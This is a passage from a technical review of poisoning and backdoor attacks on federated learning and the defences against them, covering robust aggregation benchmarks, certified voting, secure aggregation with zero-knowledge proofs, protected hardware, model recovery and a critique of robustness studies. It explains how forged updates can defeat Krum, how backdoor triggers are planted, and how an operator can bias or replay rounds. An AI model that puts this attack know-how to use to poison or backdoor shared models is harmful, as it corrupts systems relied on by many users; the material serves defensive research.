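| Plain average | 86.6 | 56.8 | 55.8 |
| Norm bounding | 86.6 | 67.6 | 58.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 | 64.3 | 61.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2 | 71.5 | 8.2 |
| Median | 84.2 | 71.0 | 59.2 |
| Bulyan | 81.1 | 71.4 | 13.4 |
| Certified voting | 74.2 | not tested | not tested |
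| CRFL (limit and noise) | 64.1 | 58.5 | 58.7 |
| Krum | 46.9 | 57.5 | 10.5 |
| FLTrust | not tested | 70.8 | 45.1 |
| FLAME | not tested | 68.0 | 20.3 |

The two studies used different set-ups, so the difference between a rule's 2021 and 2025 figures doesn't measure the damage from attacks. The rules can be compared fairly within each column. Krum lost almost 40 points in 2021 because it learns from only one client per round. Multi-Krum, which averages updates from many clients, lost almost nothing.

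No rule was best at everything. The median kept the model fairly accurate under forged updates but did nothing against backdoors. Norm bounding didn't stop backdoors either, although Dao and colleagues had found that it blocked model replacement completely. This is probably because several of the benchmark's attacks falsify only the training data, which produces updates of ordinary length that the limit barely affects. Krum and similar rules did best against backdoors, probably because updates trained on the same trigger still differ from the rest in direction.

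Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when data are uneven. Under forged updates, only FLTrust kept about 80% accuracy on average across both image collections and both ways of training, while the next best rules kept about 66%. But FLTrust had an advantage because the server's trusted data came from the same distribution as the clients' data. Some other defences may have been at a disadvantage, since the researchers attribute the poor results of two of them to settings that would have needed adjusting for each dataset.

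Shejwalkar and colleagues found that simple rules were enough, which seems to contradict this verdict, but they tested small shares of attackers in systems that pick a few clients per round. In the benchmark, every client took part in every round. In a separate test on handwritten digits with 50 clients, Krum's accuracy fell by about 35% as the malicious share rose from 10% to 48%, while FLTrust's fell by about 1%. The benchmark is therefore more informative about small groups of participants than about systems with a billion phones.

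It also measured computing time. Most of the rules based on medians or distances took 15 to 53 times as long as a plain average. DeepSight, which examines how each model behaves on up to 20,000 random inputs, took 1.7 million times as long.

### Attackers who know the rule

Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows how a defence works and lacks only its secret keys. This is sensible here because most aggregation rules are public, and an attacker can test attacks against them on his own computer. He may also infer the rule from how the shared model changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the attacker knows the exact limit used in norm bounding, and they criticise earlier papers for testing defences only with very basic attacks.

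This knowledge can matter a great deal against Krum. *Fall of Empires* describes attackers who take the average honest update, reverse it, shrink it, and all send the same result. Suppose 10 of 23 clients are attackers, which Krum should tolerate. Krum scores each update by its distances to its 11 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest score. A forged update has 9 identical copies at distance zero, so only two honest neighbours add to its score, while an honest update's score includes 11 nonzero distances. If the honest updates are scattered widely enough, Krum picks a forged one and the model takes a small step backwards. The attack is much less effective with 5 attackers among 50 clients, because 39 of the 43 neighbours used to score a forged update would be honest.

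Designers can test a defence only against the informed attackers they think of, and someone else may later devise a better attack. *FLTrust* (2020) included attacks adapted to its defence and reported that models trained with a large share of malicious clients were as good as models trained by plain averaging with no attack. The PoisonedFL attack later broke FLTrust in Xie and colleagues' long experiment, but not in Mouri and colleagues' much shorter one.

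Some recent defences still assume that attackers don't know the aggregation rule. One is *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for systems in which malicious clients behave honestly in some rounds to gain trust. The server needs at least two clients known to be honest, but it doesn't need the number of attackers. It reduces all updates to the two directions in which they differ most, groups them by closeness, and uses the known honest clients to identify the honest group. Attackers who knew this rule could try to make their changes in the directions the server discards.

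### Guarantees from voting among several models

Certified voting gives a guarantee against every attack as long as the number of malicious clients stays below a limit, whereas experiments can show only that particular attacks fail. The server divides the clients into non-overlapping groups and trains a separate model for each group. To classify an input, it runs all the models and takes the most common answer.

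A malicious client can ruin its own group's model but no other. Suppose 20 models vote on a photo, and 15 choose "bird", 4 choose "plane" and 1 chooses something else. In the worst case, each malicious client turns a vote for "bird" into a vote for "plane", which reduces the lead of 11 by two. After five such changes, "bird" still wins by 10 to 9. In general, an answer is safe from $m$ malicious clients if its lead, adjusted for the way the system breaks ties, is at least $2m$. The share of test inputs with a correct and safe answer is

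$$\mathrm{CA}(m)=\Pr\bigl(\text{lead of the correct answer}\ge 2m\bigr),$$

which researchers call certified accuracy.

The leads are small if the models are poor, and when clients' data is uneven, the models' quality depends on how the server groups the clients. FLCert, an earlier method, assigns clients to groups at random. A group might then have no clients with pictures of sevens, for example, and its model would get every seven wrong.

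In *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026), each client first trains briefly and sends an update to the server. The server sorts the updates into clusters, which should correspond to different kinds of data. It then forms groups that each contain one client from every cluster.

A test of CARVY-FL used 100 simulated clients, each holding pictures from only two of ten classes. The clients formed 20 groups of five, with each group covering all ten classes. On handwritten digits with 50 training pictures per client, CARVY-FL's accuracy without attackers was 90.2%, compared with 89.7% for FLCert. CARVY-FL guaranteed more than 80% accuracy with up to 5 malicious clients and more than 60% with up to 9. FLCert guaranteed the same levels of accuracy with up to 2 and 3 malicious clients, respectively.

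Nakada and colleagues also carried out a backdoor attack. The malicious clients put a small white square in the corner of their pictures, labelled them all as 0, and enlarged their updates to take over their group's model. When all clients trained one shared model, one to three attackers were enough to bring the attack's success rate near 100%. With 8 attackers, CARVY-FL reduced the success rate by about 50% compared with FLCert. With 10 or 11 attackers, CARVY-FL sometimes did worse than FLCert, because the experiment placed CARVY-FL's attackers in different groups, where they controlled half of the votes, while FLCert's random assignment put some attackers in the same group.

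The guarantee has a gap because it assumes that a malicious client affects only its own group, whereas in CARVY-FL the groups depend on the updates that clients send at the start. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could falsify this first update to influence where the server places the malicious client. The attacker might also change the clusters, and therefore other clients' groups. FLCert avoids this problem because it assigns each client to a group using only the client's identifier.

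Certified voting also works much better for dozens of clients than for millions of phones, because the guarantee covers a number of attackers rather than a percentage. To withstand 100,000 malicious phones, which is 0.01% of a billion, an answer would need a lead of 200,000 votes, so the server would have to train at least 200,000 models. At 5.6 megabytes each, the size of Google's next-word model, they would take up about 1.1 terabytes on every phone that used them.

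### Attackers and unusual users look alike

Suppose 1% of a keyboard's users speak a dialect with a word that nobody else uses. Their phones send +1 for a parameter connected with this word, and all the others send 0. The plain average is 0.01, so the model learns the word over many rounds. The median is 0, as is a trimmed mean that removes at least 1% at each end, so with either of these the model never learns the word. Both methods would also block the same updates if they came from attackers planting a false suggestion, which would be the desired result. Norm bounding also treats the two groups alike, but it leaves each with a small influence.

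Looking at errors instead of distances doesn't resolve the conflict. *FedPCA* (2025) found that the shared model makes larger errors on clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels than on ordinary clients. Methods designed to help neglected users give more weight to clients with large errors, including those with wrong labels, while methods designed to resist poisoning give less weight to both groups.

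The mimic attack exploits this conflict. The malicious clients copy one honest client's update, so that client's data are counted several times and everyone else's carry less weight. A filter cannot reject the copies by their content without also rejecting the original. In the experiments of Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the attack lowered average accuracy on handwritten digits by only 1.4 percentage points, far less than the other attacks that forge updates did. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 65.5%, about as much as Min-Max and Min-Sum did.

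A false alarm also has consequences for the device's user. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists exclusion from later training, damage to the client's reputation and, in systems that reward participation, lost payments. It recommends that developers weigh these consequences against the harm an undetected attacker would do. For a free keyboard app, the main effect is that suggestions suit wrongly flagged users less well than they suit other people.

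EnCAgg is designed to keep more updates from unusual users. After the server first groups the updates, some honest ones lie alone outside the honest group. The server then generates artificial points along the group's edge and groups everything again. If an isolated update is close enough, these points connect it to the group and the server keeps it. Updates farther away remain excluded, so the method helps somewhat unusual users more than very unusual ones.

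An attacker can also target such users directly. *Fairis* (2026) considers attacks that leave overall accuracy almost unchanged but make the model less fair to particular groups. The forged updates have ordinary lengths and lie among the honest ones, so they are not the outliers that Krum, the median and the trimmed mean are designed to remove. *Fairis* therefore weights updates by a fairness score rather than by their distance from one another.

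## What can be checked when the server cannot see the updates?

Most aggregation rules compare the clients' updates with one another, so the server has to see them. This weakens privacy. Researchers have reconstructed private training data from clients' updates, as Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) point out in *RoFL*. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates, but it also hides forged updates.

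### How the masks cancel out

Suppose phones A, B and C have updates of 2, 5 and −1. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number: 40 for A and B, 17 for A and C, and 88 for B and C. One phone in each pair adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it:

- A sends 2 + 40 + 17 = 59.
- B sends 5 − 40 + 88 = 53.
- C sends −1 − 17 − 88 = −106.

The three values add up to 6, the same as 2 + 5 − 1, because each random number is added once and subtracted once.

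Real systems make the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. If the limit is 1,000, C sends 894 instead of −106, and the total of 1,006 wraps around to 6. When every random number from 0 to 999 is equally likely, the 894 could correspond to any update.

Phones often lose their connection partway through a round. If C drops out before sending its value, the values from A and B add up to 112, which still includes the numbers they share with C, 17 and 88. The remaining phones help the server reconstruct those two numbers, and subtracting them leaves 7, the sum of A's and B's updates.

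The server cannot calculate a median from the sum. Updates of 0, 0 and 6 would also add up to 6, but their median is 0 instead of 2. The server also cannot inspect any single phone's update. If C forges an update of −1,000, the total is −993, which looks wrong but doesn't show which phone is responsible.

General cryptographic methods can calculate a median from hidden numbers, but Lycklama and colleagues consider them far too inefficient here. In *EIFFeL*, Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021) explain that even checking and adding up the updates this way takes at least one multiplication for each parameter in each client's update. With 5,000 phones and a model of 1.4 million parameters, that is at least 7 billion multiplications, each of which generally requires the participants to exchange messages.

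Defences that need only the sum or the finished model still work. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues list voting among models trained on different groups of clients, CRFL, and SparseFed, which changes only the parameters where the combined update is largest. Clients can still vote on each new model, as in BaFFLe.

Norm bounding is harder to enforce when the server sees only the sum of the updates. The server could shorten the sum from −993 to −6, but the model would still move in the wrong direction. The limit has to apply to each update before the phone masks it, and a malicious phone will not shorten its own update.

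### Proving that a hidden update is short enough

In RoFL, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, each client proves that its hidden update obeys the limit. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For each parameter, the client first sends a commitment to its change $w$:

$$\bigl(g^{w}h^{r},\; g^{r}\bigr),$$

where $r$ is the mask, and $g$ and $h$ are public values. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The server cannot read $w$, and the client cannot change it afterwards.

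When the server multiplies all the clients' commitments, the exponents add up, so the first part becomes $g^{\sum w}h^{\sum r}$. The clients help the server compute the sum of the masks, $\sum r$, as in ordinary secure aggregation. The server can then remove the factor $h^{\sum r}$ and find the sum of the changes, $\sum w$.

The client also proves that each change lies within a permitted range. To limit the length of the whole update, it commits to the square of each change and proves that the squares add up to less than the squared limit. The range proof is still needed because large numbers wrap around. If they wrap around at 1,000, a change of 100 has a square of 10,000, which becomes 0, so a huge update could appear to have zero length.

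Honest updates become shorter as the model improves, so a fixed limit on length lets an attacker's update exceed them by more late in training. In RoFL, the server can instead collect the lengths of the clients' updates and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. The clients don't have to prove these lengths, since a minority of false reports cannot move the median far. The server learns the lengths, but Lycklama and colleagues think this reduces privacy only slightly.

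Proving that an update stays within a limit takes a lot of computing and data. For an update with 8,192 parameters, a client took 5.5 seconds to produce the proof and the server took 0.57 seconds to check it. The client had to send about 1.6 megabytes, nearly 50 times the size of the plain update at four bytes per parameter. This proof limited each parameter separately, and limiting the update's total length requires more resources. The test also ran on a powerful cloud computer, not a phone. If computing time and data grew in proportion to the number of parameters, Google's next-word model with 1.4 million parameters would require about 16 minutes of computing and 270 megabytes per client in each round.

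RoFL reduces this overhead by letting the server check only a random sample of parameters when the limit applies to each one separately. The server chooses the sample after the clients have committed to their updates. If 1% of the parameters exceed the limit, a sample of 500 misses all of them only 0.7% of the time. Sampling doesn't work for a limit on total length, because a single unchecked parameter could make the sum of squares wrap around. With such a limit, clients can instead train a compressed version of the model with fewer parameters.

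In Lycklama and colleagues' design, the server rejects any update whose proof fails and flags the client that sent it. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues object that the masks cancel only if every client's update is included, so one invalid update forces the server to abandon the round. An attacker with 0.1% of devices could stop about 5% of rounds if each had 50 clients, and 99% if each had 5,000.

### Dividing the check among servers or clients

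An earlier system, Prio, divides the work between two or more servers that must not cooperate to read the data. With two servers and numbers that wrap around at 1,000, a client could split the value 5 into 812 and 193, which add up to 1,005 and wrap around to 5. The client sends one part to each server. Each server adds up the parts it receives from all clients, and combining the two totals gives the sum of the clients' values. The servers also check each client's proof jointly, without seeing the value.

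Using two servers takes far fewer computing resources than using one, but a company would need an independent partner that did as much work as the company itself. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider this unrealistic for federated learning. They argue that it would make sense only if two companies, such as Meta and Google, wanted to train a model together.

EIFFeL needs only one server, because the clients check one another's proofs. Suppose at most one client is malicious. A client can hide the value 5 in the line $5+3x$ and give the other clients one point each, with heights of 8, 11, 14 and so on. Any two points determine the line and so its value at $x=0$, but a single point is compatible with every value.

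Each client can add the points it holds from different updates, and the results lie on a new line whose value at $x=0$ is the sum of the updates. If one client reports a false point, the other points still lie on the line, so with enough clients the server can correct the error. To handle more malicious clients, EIFFeL uses curves that take more points to determine. The server can correct all the errors and remove invalid updates as long as fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious.

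EIFFeL can enforce any rule that applies a public formula to one update at a time. Such a rule might limit the update's length or its distance from an update the server computed on its own data. Krum and the median aren't rules of this kind, because they compare clients' updates with one another.

The table shows the costs of EIFFeL with 100 clients, 10 of them malicious.

| Images | Model parameters | Numbers sent after compression | Time per round | Data per client and round |
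|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 1,000 | 2.4 seconds | 13.3 MB |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 70,000 | 5,000 | 10.7 seconds | 65.8 MB |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 273,000 | 10,000 | 20.5 seconds | 132 MB |

The rules usually worked about as well on the compressed, hidden updates as on visible ones, but accuracy on the photos fell by about 7%. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider the amount of data acceptable because a client seldom takes part and 132 megabytes equals 26 seconds of high-definition video. But the amount grows with the square of the number of clients if the malicious share stays the same. With 5,000 clients in a round, even the smallest model in the table would require about 33 gigabytes per phone.

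### False data that pass the check

A valid proof shows that an update obeys the rule, but not that the client trained on true data. If someone types a false rumour into an unaltered phone, the phone still produces a correctly computed update of ordinary length, with a valid proof.

Lycklama and colleagues found that a limit on the length of updates stopped an attacker from inserting a backdoor in a single round. They then let one malicious client take part in every round, along with 29 honest clients when the model classified handwritten digits or 39 when it classified photos. When the attacker tried to make the model misread ordinary sevens as ones, or green cars as birds, the backdoor worked less than 10% of the time.

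With rare inputs, however, a backdoor for sevens written in the European style worked half the time after 75 rounds, and one for Southwest Airlines planes did so after 500. The attacker could also use false training data instead of forged updates, with at least half the success rate in these experiments.

Lycklama and colleagues still recommend limiting the length of updates, because few attackers could take part round after round. They estimate that an attacker would need more than 1% of all clients to take part that often, a far larger share than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible in a very large system.

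### Finding misbehaving clients from sums over groups

The server can sometimes identify a malicious client without seeing any single update, by comparing the sums for overlapping groups. FedGT, a method described by Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025), in *Detect & Score*, works this way. Suppose five clients form three groups:

| Group | Clients |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, D |
| 2 | B, D, E |
| 3 | A, D, E |

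The server receives the sum of the updates from each group and tests each resulting model on its own data. If all three models are poor, D is probably malicious, because it is the only client in all three groups. If only the first and third are poor, A is probably malicious. But all three would also be poor if A and B were both malicious, so the server could wrongly identify D. FedGT therefore calculates how likely each client is to be malicious, and using more groups makes the result clearer.

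The server cannot work out any single client's update from these three sums, but it can subtract the third from the first to get the difference between C's and E's updates. Repeating the test with different groups weakens privacy further. Late in training, a client's model hardly changes from one round to the next, so the server can combine sums from different rounds almost as if they came from the same round.

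Another method, QI, scores clients by whether the groups they belong to improve the model. In its original form, it compares successive rounds. If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, its clients gain a point and the previous round's clients lose one. If a round doesn't improve the model at all, its clients lose a point.

Xhemrishi and colleagues adapted QI to overlapping groups and tested both methods with 15 clients, of which 1, 3, 5 or 7 were attackers. The table gives the range of scores after 20 rounds, where 1 means the method found every attacker and flagged no honest client. The last column gives scores for simply comparing each client's update with the average, which normally requires the server to see the updates.

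| Data | QI | FedGT | Comparison with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, evenly distributed | 0.97–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Photos, unevenly distributed | 0.72–0.88 | 0.42–0.70 | 0.38–0.74 |
| Pictures of skin lesions, unevenly distributed | 0.80–0.91 | 0.59–0.90 | 0.68–1.00 |

On the uneven photos, QI did better than the comparison that uses individual updates, so hiding the updates didn't always make detection worse. But both group methods made more mistakes when data were uneven, as they usually are on personal devices.

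The tested versions suit organisations better than phones because the same clients have to take part repeatedly in groups that the server arranges, and most phones take part only once. The server also needs suitable test data, and measuring ordinary accuracy alone won't reveal a backdoor.

### What attestation and protected hardware prove

Attestation checks the software instead of the update. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key. Altering the program changes the fingerprint, so the recipient can check for alterations by comparing the signed fingerprint with the approved version's.

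Attestation on a phone can show the server that the approved training program is running, which makes it much harder to forge updates or skip the privacy noise. But the approved program will still learn from false input. Approval also doesn't guarantee that software is free of malware, since the XCPE malware came on certified devices.

Attestation on a server protects users. The aggregation program runs in a protected part of the processor, whose memory the server's operator cannot read. Phones check the program's fingerprint before sending it their encrypted updates. The program decrypts and combines the updates, and releases only the result.

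Protected hardware therefore allows the defences that secure aggregation prevents. The program can apply Krum or a median to the individual updates without showing them to the operator. In *DIST-FL*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) write that standard robust rules inside the protected program can "readily" neutralise attacks by clients. But almost no rule tested in the benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues was robust when data were uneven.

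### How an operator can bias a protected server

Protected hardware cannot stop its operator from controlling what reaches it. The operator can use this control to bias the model without falsifying any updates, and Wu and colleagues describe two ways to do so. He can block some clients' updates before they reach the program, because he controls the network connection. He can also restart the program from an old saved state and repeat the selection of clients until he gets the result he wants.

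Wu and colleagues simulated both kinds of bias on CIFAR-10. When the operator let only 20 clients take part in each round instead of 50, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 72%. When the operator excluded clients with pictures of trucks, the model recognised only 12.5% of trucks, compared with 84% when their proposed defence prevented the exclusion. The second result covers only trucks, which make up a tenth of the test photos, so overall accuracy would fall by only about 7 percentage points if the other classes were unaffected.

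In the experiment, the operator knew which clients had pictures of trucks. Wu and colleagues argue that an operator who didn't know could find out by trial and error. He would exclude some clients, see how the model changed, restore the old state and try another group.

Repeating a round can also reveal an individual update. If the program averages the updates of $k$ clients, the operator can run it once with all of them and once without client $j$. From the two averages, $G_1$ and $G_2$, he gets

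$$\Delta_j=k\,G_1-(k-1)\,G_2 .$$

Phones A, B and C send updates of 2, 5 and −1, which average 2. Without C, the average is 3.5, so C's update is 3 × 2 − 2 × 3.5 = −1.

DIST-FL prevents both attacks by using several protected servers, a majority of which must be honest. A shared record that nobody can rewrite stores the selection of clients and the result of each round, so the operator of one server cannot secretly repeat a round. To prevent blocking, the server leading the round publishes a list of the updates it has received, and the others send it any that are missing. If two of five servers are malicious, the leader must wait for confirmation from three, so at least one of these is honest and will pass on the updates it has received.

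This protection roughly doubled the training time. DIST-FL took about 2,350 seconds to reach 84% accuracy, while a single protected server took about 1,210 seconds. A method that used cryptography instead of protected hardware had reached only 39% after 2,097 seconds.

The system also rests on strong assumptions. It doesn't defend against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes. If one company runs all the servers, an insider with access to most of them could defeat the protection.

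Wu and colleagues assessed five earlier designs with protected servers and found that an operator could bias the selection of clients in all of them. Only Google's design prevented the operator from replaying a round. It keeps a record that nobody can rewrite, but it doesn't stop the operator from blocking updates before they reach the protected program.

### Returning to a clean model

If poisoning gets through, the simplest remedy is to go back to a model saved before the attack. This needs no records about individual clients and little storage. Saving Google's 5.6-megabyte next-word model after each of 10,000 rounds would take 56 gigabytes. But the provider has to know when the attack began, and it loses all the training from honest clients since then.

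Subtracting the attacker's updates from the current model does not remove all of his influence, because honest clients have calculated later updates from the model he changed. The provider could retrain without him, but honest clients would have to repeat all their training.

FedRecover tries to avoid most of this work by estimating what the honest clients would have sent. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, describe how it works. During the original training, the server saves the shared model $w_t$ and each client's update $\Delta_k^t$ in every round. After removing the clients it believes to be malicious, it goes through the rounds again with a recovered model $\hat w_t$ and estimates each remaining client's update as

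$$\hat\Delta_k^t=\Delta_k^t+H_k^t\,(\hat w_t-w_t).$$

As in the ACE attack, $H$ describes how a client's update changes as the model's parameters change. The server estimates $H$ from past rounds. Suppose a client sent an update of 0.8 when a parameter was 2.0, and its update grows by 0.4 for each 1.0 decrease in the parameter. If the parameter is 1.5 in the recovered model, the server estimates an update of 1.0.

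Estimation errors can build up, so the server requests real updates from clients in the first and last rounds, at regular intervals in between, and whenever an estimate looks abnormal.

Khan and colleagues tested FedRecover after an attack by 20% of clients. On MNIST, the attack reduced accuracy from 92% to 80%, and FedRecover brought it back to 91%. On two harder datasets, accuracy remained below its original level, by 11 percentage points on FEMNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10.

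Retraining sometimes gave higher accuracy for the same amount of communication. In one test, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy using real updates in a fifth of its rounds. Training from scratch with only honest clients, for as many rounds as FedRecover used real updates, reached about 80%.

Recovery also depends on identifying the attackers. FLDetector, which flags clients whose updates differ from what the server predicts, missed every malicious client on FEMNIST. Malicious clients that escape detection can take part in the recovery and poison the model again.

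FedRecover relies on saved updates, which took up about 200 gigabytes for the small MNIST model and would take up about 280 terabytes for a next-word model trained by 5,000 phones in each of 10,000 rounds. Even with this archive, a phone that took part only once would leave too little history for estimating its later updates. Khan and colleagues therefore consider FedRecover incompatible with cross-device systems.

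Such an archive is also a privacy risk, because the updates may reveal private data and the archive records which client sent each one. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation limits how long organisations may keep data that can be traced to a person. If stored updates fall under that rule, a provider may have to delete them before anyone discovers the attack. With secure aggregation, the server never has the individual updates, so it can return to an earlier shared model but cannot use FedRecover.

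## How great is the danger to systems in use?

Published experiments on poisoning give conflicting results. Xie and colleagues attacked nine aggregation methods with fake clients and often left the model no better than guessing. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning on phones is highly robust in practice, even with simple defences. The two teams made very different assumptions about how many clients an attacker controls. Xie and colleagues used one fake client for every five genuine ones, while Shejwalkar and colleagues consider one compromised device in 1,000 realistic for data poisoning and one in 10,000 for forged updates. The danger to a real system depends on which of these conditions it resembles, and on whether the finding of robustness is correct.

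### The evidence that large systems are robust

Earlier studies of untargeted attacks typically simulated 50 to 100 clients, all of which took part in every round, with 20% to 50% of them compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues wanted conditions closer to those of phones. They split each person's handwritten characters in the 3,400-person FEMNIST collection into ten uneven parts, which gave them 34,000 clients. They also spread the CIFAR-10 photos over 1,000 clients and the Purchase shopping records over 5,000. The server picked 25 or 50 clients per round and trained for 500 or 1,000 rounds.

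The table shows the accuracy they report, in percent, when the server took a plain average of the updates.

| Task | No attack | False data on 0.1% of clients | Forged updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the same shares of compromised clients lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point on all three tasks, and even a share of 1% usually lowered it by less.

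The data-poisoning attacks also used more data than a phone could easily process. Each compromised client trained on 20,000 false examples for FEMNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10, about 1,000 times as many examples as an honest client had. The researchers made the false examples by pooling the compromised clients' data, adding small random changes and flipping the labels. They think a phone could process at most 100 times the average client's data in the short time a training round allows.

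The attacker can choose the false labels by a fixed rule, or can train a stand-in model and give each example the label to which that model assigns the lowest probability. The second method worked less well when the stand-in had a different design from the real model. An attacker who can only type false data into phones may well not know the real model's design.

For models shared among organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only data poisoning. They assumed that each organisation collects data from many users, some of whom supply false records. The attack had no effect when these malicious users were spread evenly, because honest users outnumbered them in every organisation. It also had no effect when they were concentrated in a few organisations, because the honest organisations outweighed those few. The researchers did not test forged updates from organisations, since they consider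 a lasting break-in at a bank or hospital unlikely. Their conclusion that organisations face little danger therefore depends partly on that judgement.

They also doubt that poisoning is worth the trouble, because someone with enough control over phones to forge updates could change how the app behaves on them directly. For example, the attacker could make a keyboard recommend a particular bank without changing the shared model. But this would affect only the phones the attacker controls, while a poisoned model could reach everyone else who uses the app.

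### How far the figures support the conclusion

Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the damage from an attack as

$$I=\max_t A_t-\max_t A^{*}_t ,$$

where $A_t$ is the model's accuracy after round $t$ without an attack, and $A^{*}_t$ is its accuracy with one. The formula compares the best round of each training run, not the last. If a model reaches 80% in round 300 and an attack then permanently reduces it to guessing, the formula still counts it as 80% accurate.

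This matters most when attackers forge updates and the server takes a plain average. In that experiment, the attackers could multiply their updates by a factor such as $10^{20}$. Shejwalkar and colleagues write that the model stops learning as soon as the server selects a single compromised client. On FEMNIST, the server selected 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, making 25,000 selections. If 0.01% of clients were compromised, it would select one only two or three times, and the first would appear after about 200 rounds on average. The accuracy of 73.4% may therefore mainly reflect how much the model had learned by then.

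The measure has some practical meaning, because a provider that saves every version could still release the best one. But it would be much less reassuring for a system with large rounds. If the server picks 5,000 phones at a time and 0.01% are compromised, the first forged update would arrive in the second or third round on average, when the model has learned almost nothing. The claim that a plain average is robust thus depends on small rounds to delay the first forged update, which a server that limits the length of updates doesn't need.

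For the photos, which are divided among 1,000 clients, a malicious share of 0.01% is a tenth of a client. For the shopping records it is half a client, and only FEMNIST, with 3.4, has at least one. The paper does not explain how the researchers simulated fractions of a client. They may have made each selected client malicious with a probability of 0.01%, which would imitate a much larger population. If they instead used one fixed malicious client for the photos, the true share was 0.1%, and the attacker took part in about 25 of the 1,000 rounds instead of two or three.

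The paper's figures are not always consistent. Its introduction gives a loss of 10 points on FEMNIST from forged updates and 2 points from false data. In its results section the order of harm is reversed, with a loss of about 2 points from forged updates and about 5 from false data. A later passage calls the effect of false data on FEMNIST negligible with up to 1% of clients compromised, even when each compromised client has 1,000 times the average amount of data. The experiment that found a loss of 5 points used about the same amount.

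To explain why untargeted attacks matter, Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a real service, because a competitor could profit from it. By that standard, the losses of 10, 3.7 and 9 points from forged updates in their table are also significant, yet they present these losses as evidence that a plain average is highly robust. Their results with simple defences are more convincing, since a loss of one point or less is small by either standard.

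The experiments tested only attacks on general accuracy, so these defences are convincing only against those. A system can keep its accuracy within one point of normal and still contain a backdoor. In an appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor into a system with state-of-the-art defences, even though the same method has no effect as an untargeted attack on an undefended system. In the benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, norm bounding did not reduce the success of backdoors, though every client took part in every round.

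Two of the four researchers, Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage, worked at Google, which runs one of the largest systems of this kind. They knew more about real systems than most academics do, but Google benefits if people consider such systems safe. The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% come largely from publications by Google researchers and discussions at a Google workshop. Outsiders can't easily check these limits, because the number of compromised phones in such a system isn't public.

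### Backdoors under less favourable conditions

Chen and colleagues tested published attacks without some of the attacker's usual advantages. They simulated 100 clients, and the server picked 10 at random in each round. Between 1% and 10% of clients were compromised. These clients could share information with one another but could not see honest updates, and they were not supposed to enlarge their own updates. The server averaged the updates it received, weighted by the amount of data, and had no defence against poisoning.

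The researchers tested up to six backdoor attacks on each of six tasks. Two tasks used images, two used text (film reviews and news articles), and two used tables of hospital or shopping records. They ran each attack under ideal and practical conditions. In the ideal conditions, all clients had equally fast devices, reliable connections and similar data, except that the FEMNIST handwriting images stayed divided by writer. In the practical conditions, data were uneven across clients, slower devices did less training, and some updates never arrived.

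Chen and colleagues also changed how they scored the attacks. Many studies report how often a backdoor works after the last round, which can be a lucky moment. If $a_t$ is the success rate after round $t$ and training lasts $T$ rounds, they instead calculated roughly

$$\text{average success}=\frac{1}{0.1\,T}\sum_{t=0.9T}^{T} a_t ,$$

along with the spread of $a_t$ over the same rounds. A backdoor that works 90% of the time in one round and 10% in the next would average 50% and have a large spread.

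Several attacks worked almost every time on many of the tasks under ideal conditions, but under practical conditions the results depended much more on the task. On the hospital records, a backdoor with rare inputs remained effective, while the divided trigger, model replacement and Neurotoxin did poorly no matter what share of clients was compromised. On the shopping records, the divided trigger worked well at one share of compromised clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share, so a developer would have noticed.

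Several backdoors still worked well on the CIFAR-10 photos and on both text tasks, though on the photos the success rate could vary widely from round to round. The stronger text attacks had high success rates and reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly, which makes them more worrying for anyone who fine-tunes a language model on users' devices.

More compromised clients did not always make an attack stronger. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that poisoning is unreliable in practice, but chance may explain part of the result when only a few of 100 clients are malicious.

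The weak results for model replacement should also be treated with caution. That attack relies on enlarging the malicious update, which the practical rules forbid. Chen and colleagues argue that a sensible attacker would avoid it because it damages ordinary accuracy. But in experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an enlarged update inserted a backdoor in one round without such damage. The rule may therefore exclude an attack that would have worked on an unprotected server.

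It is also unclear which change weakened the attacks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to random client selection, uneven data, slow devices and lost connections. But the settings they list for the ideal and practical conditions do not differ in how the server selects clients. The comparison may therefore show the effect of differences between clients, but not the effect of random selection.

The data were not very uneven, either. The researchers divided them among clients using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard method with one adjustable number that makes the split more uneven as it gets smaller. They set it to 0.9, whereas Khan and colleagues used values from 0.5 to 0.1 in similar tests.

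These supposedly practical conditions still favour the attacker more than a phone system would. One compromised client among 100 takes part in a tenth of the rounds, or about 200 of the 2,000 in the image experiments, and supplies one of ten updates each time. If an attacker controls 0.01% of phones and the server picks 50 per round, one of the attacker's phones takes part about once in 200 rounds and supplies one of 50 updates. The experiments are a better guide to an app with few users, or to a group of organisations, than to Gboard.

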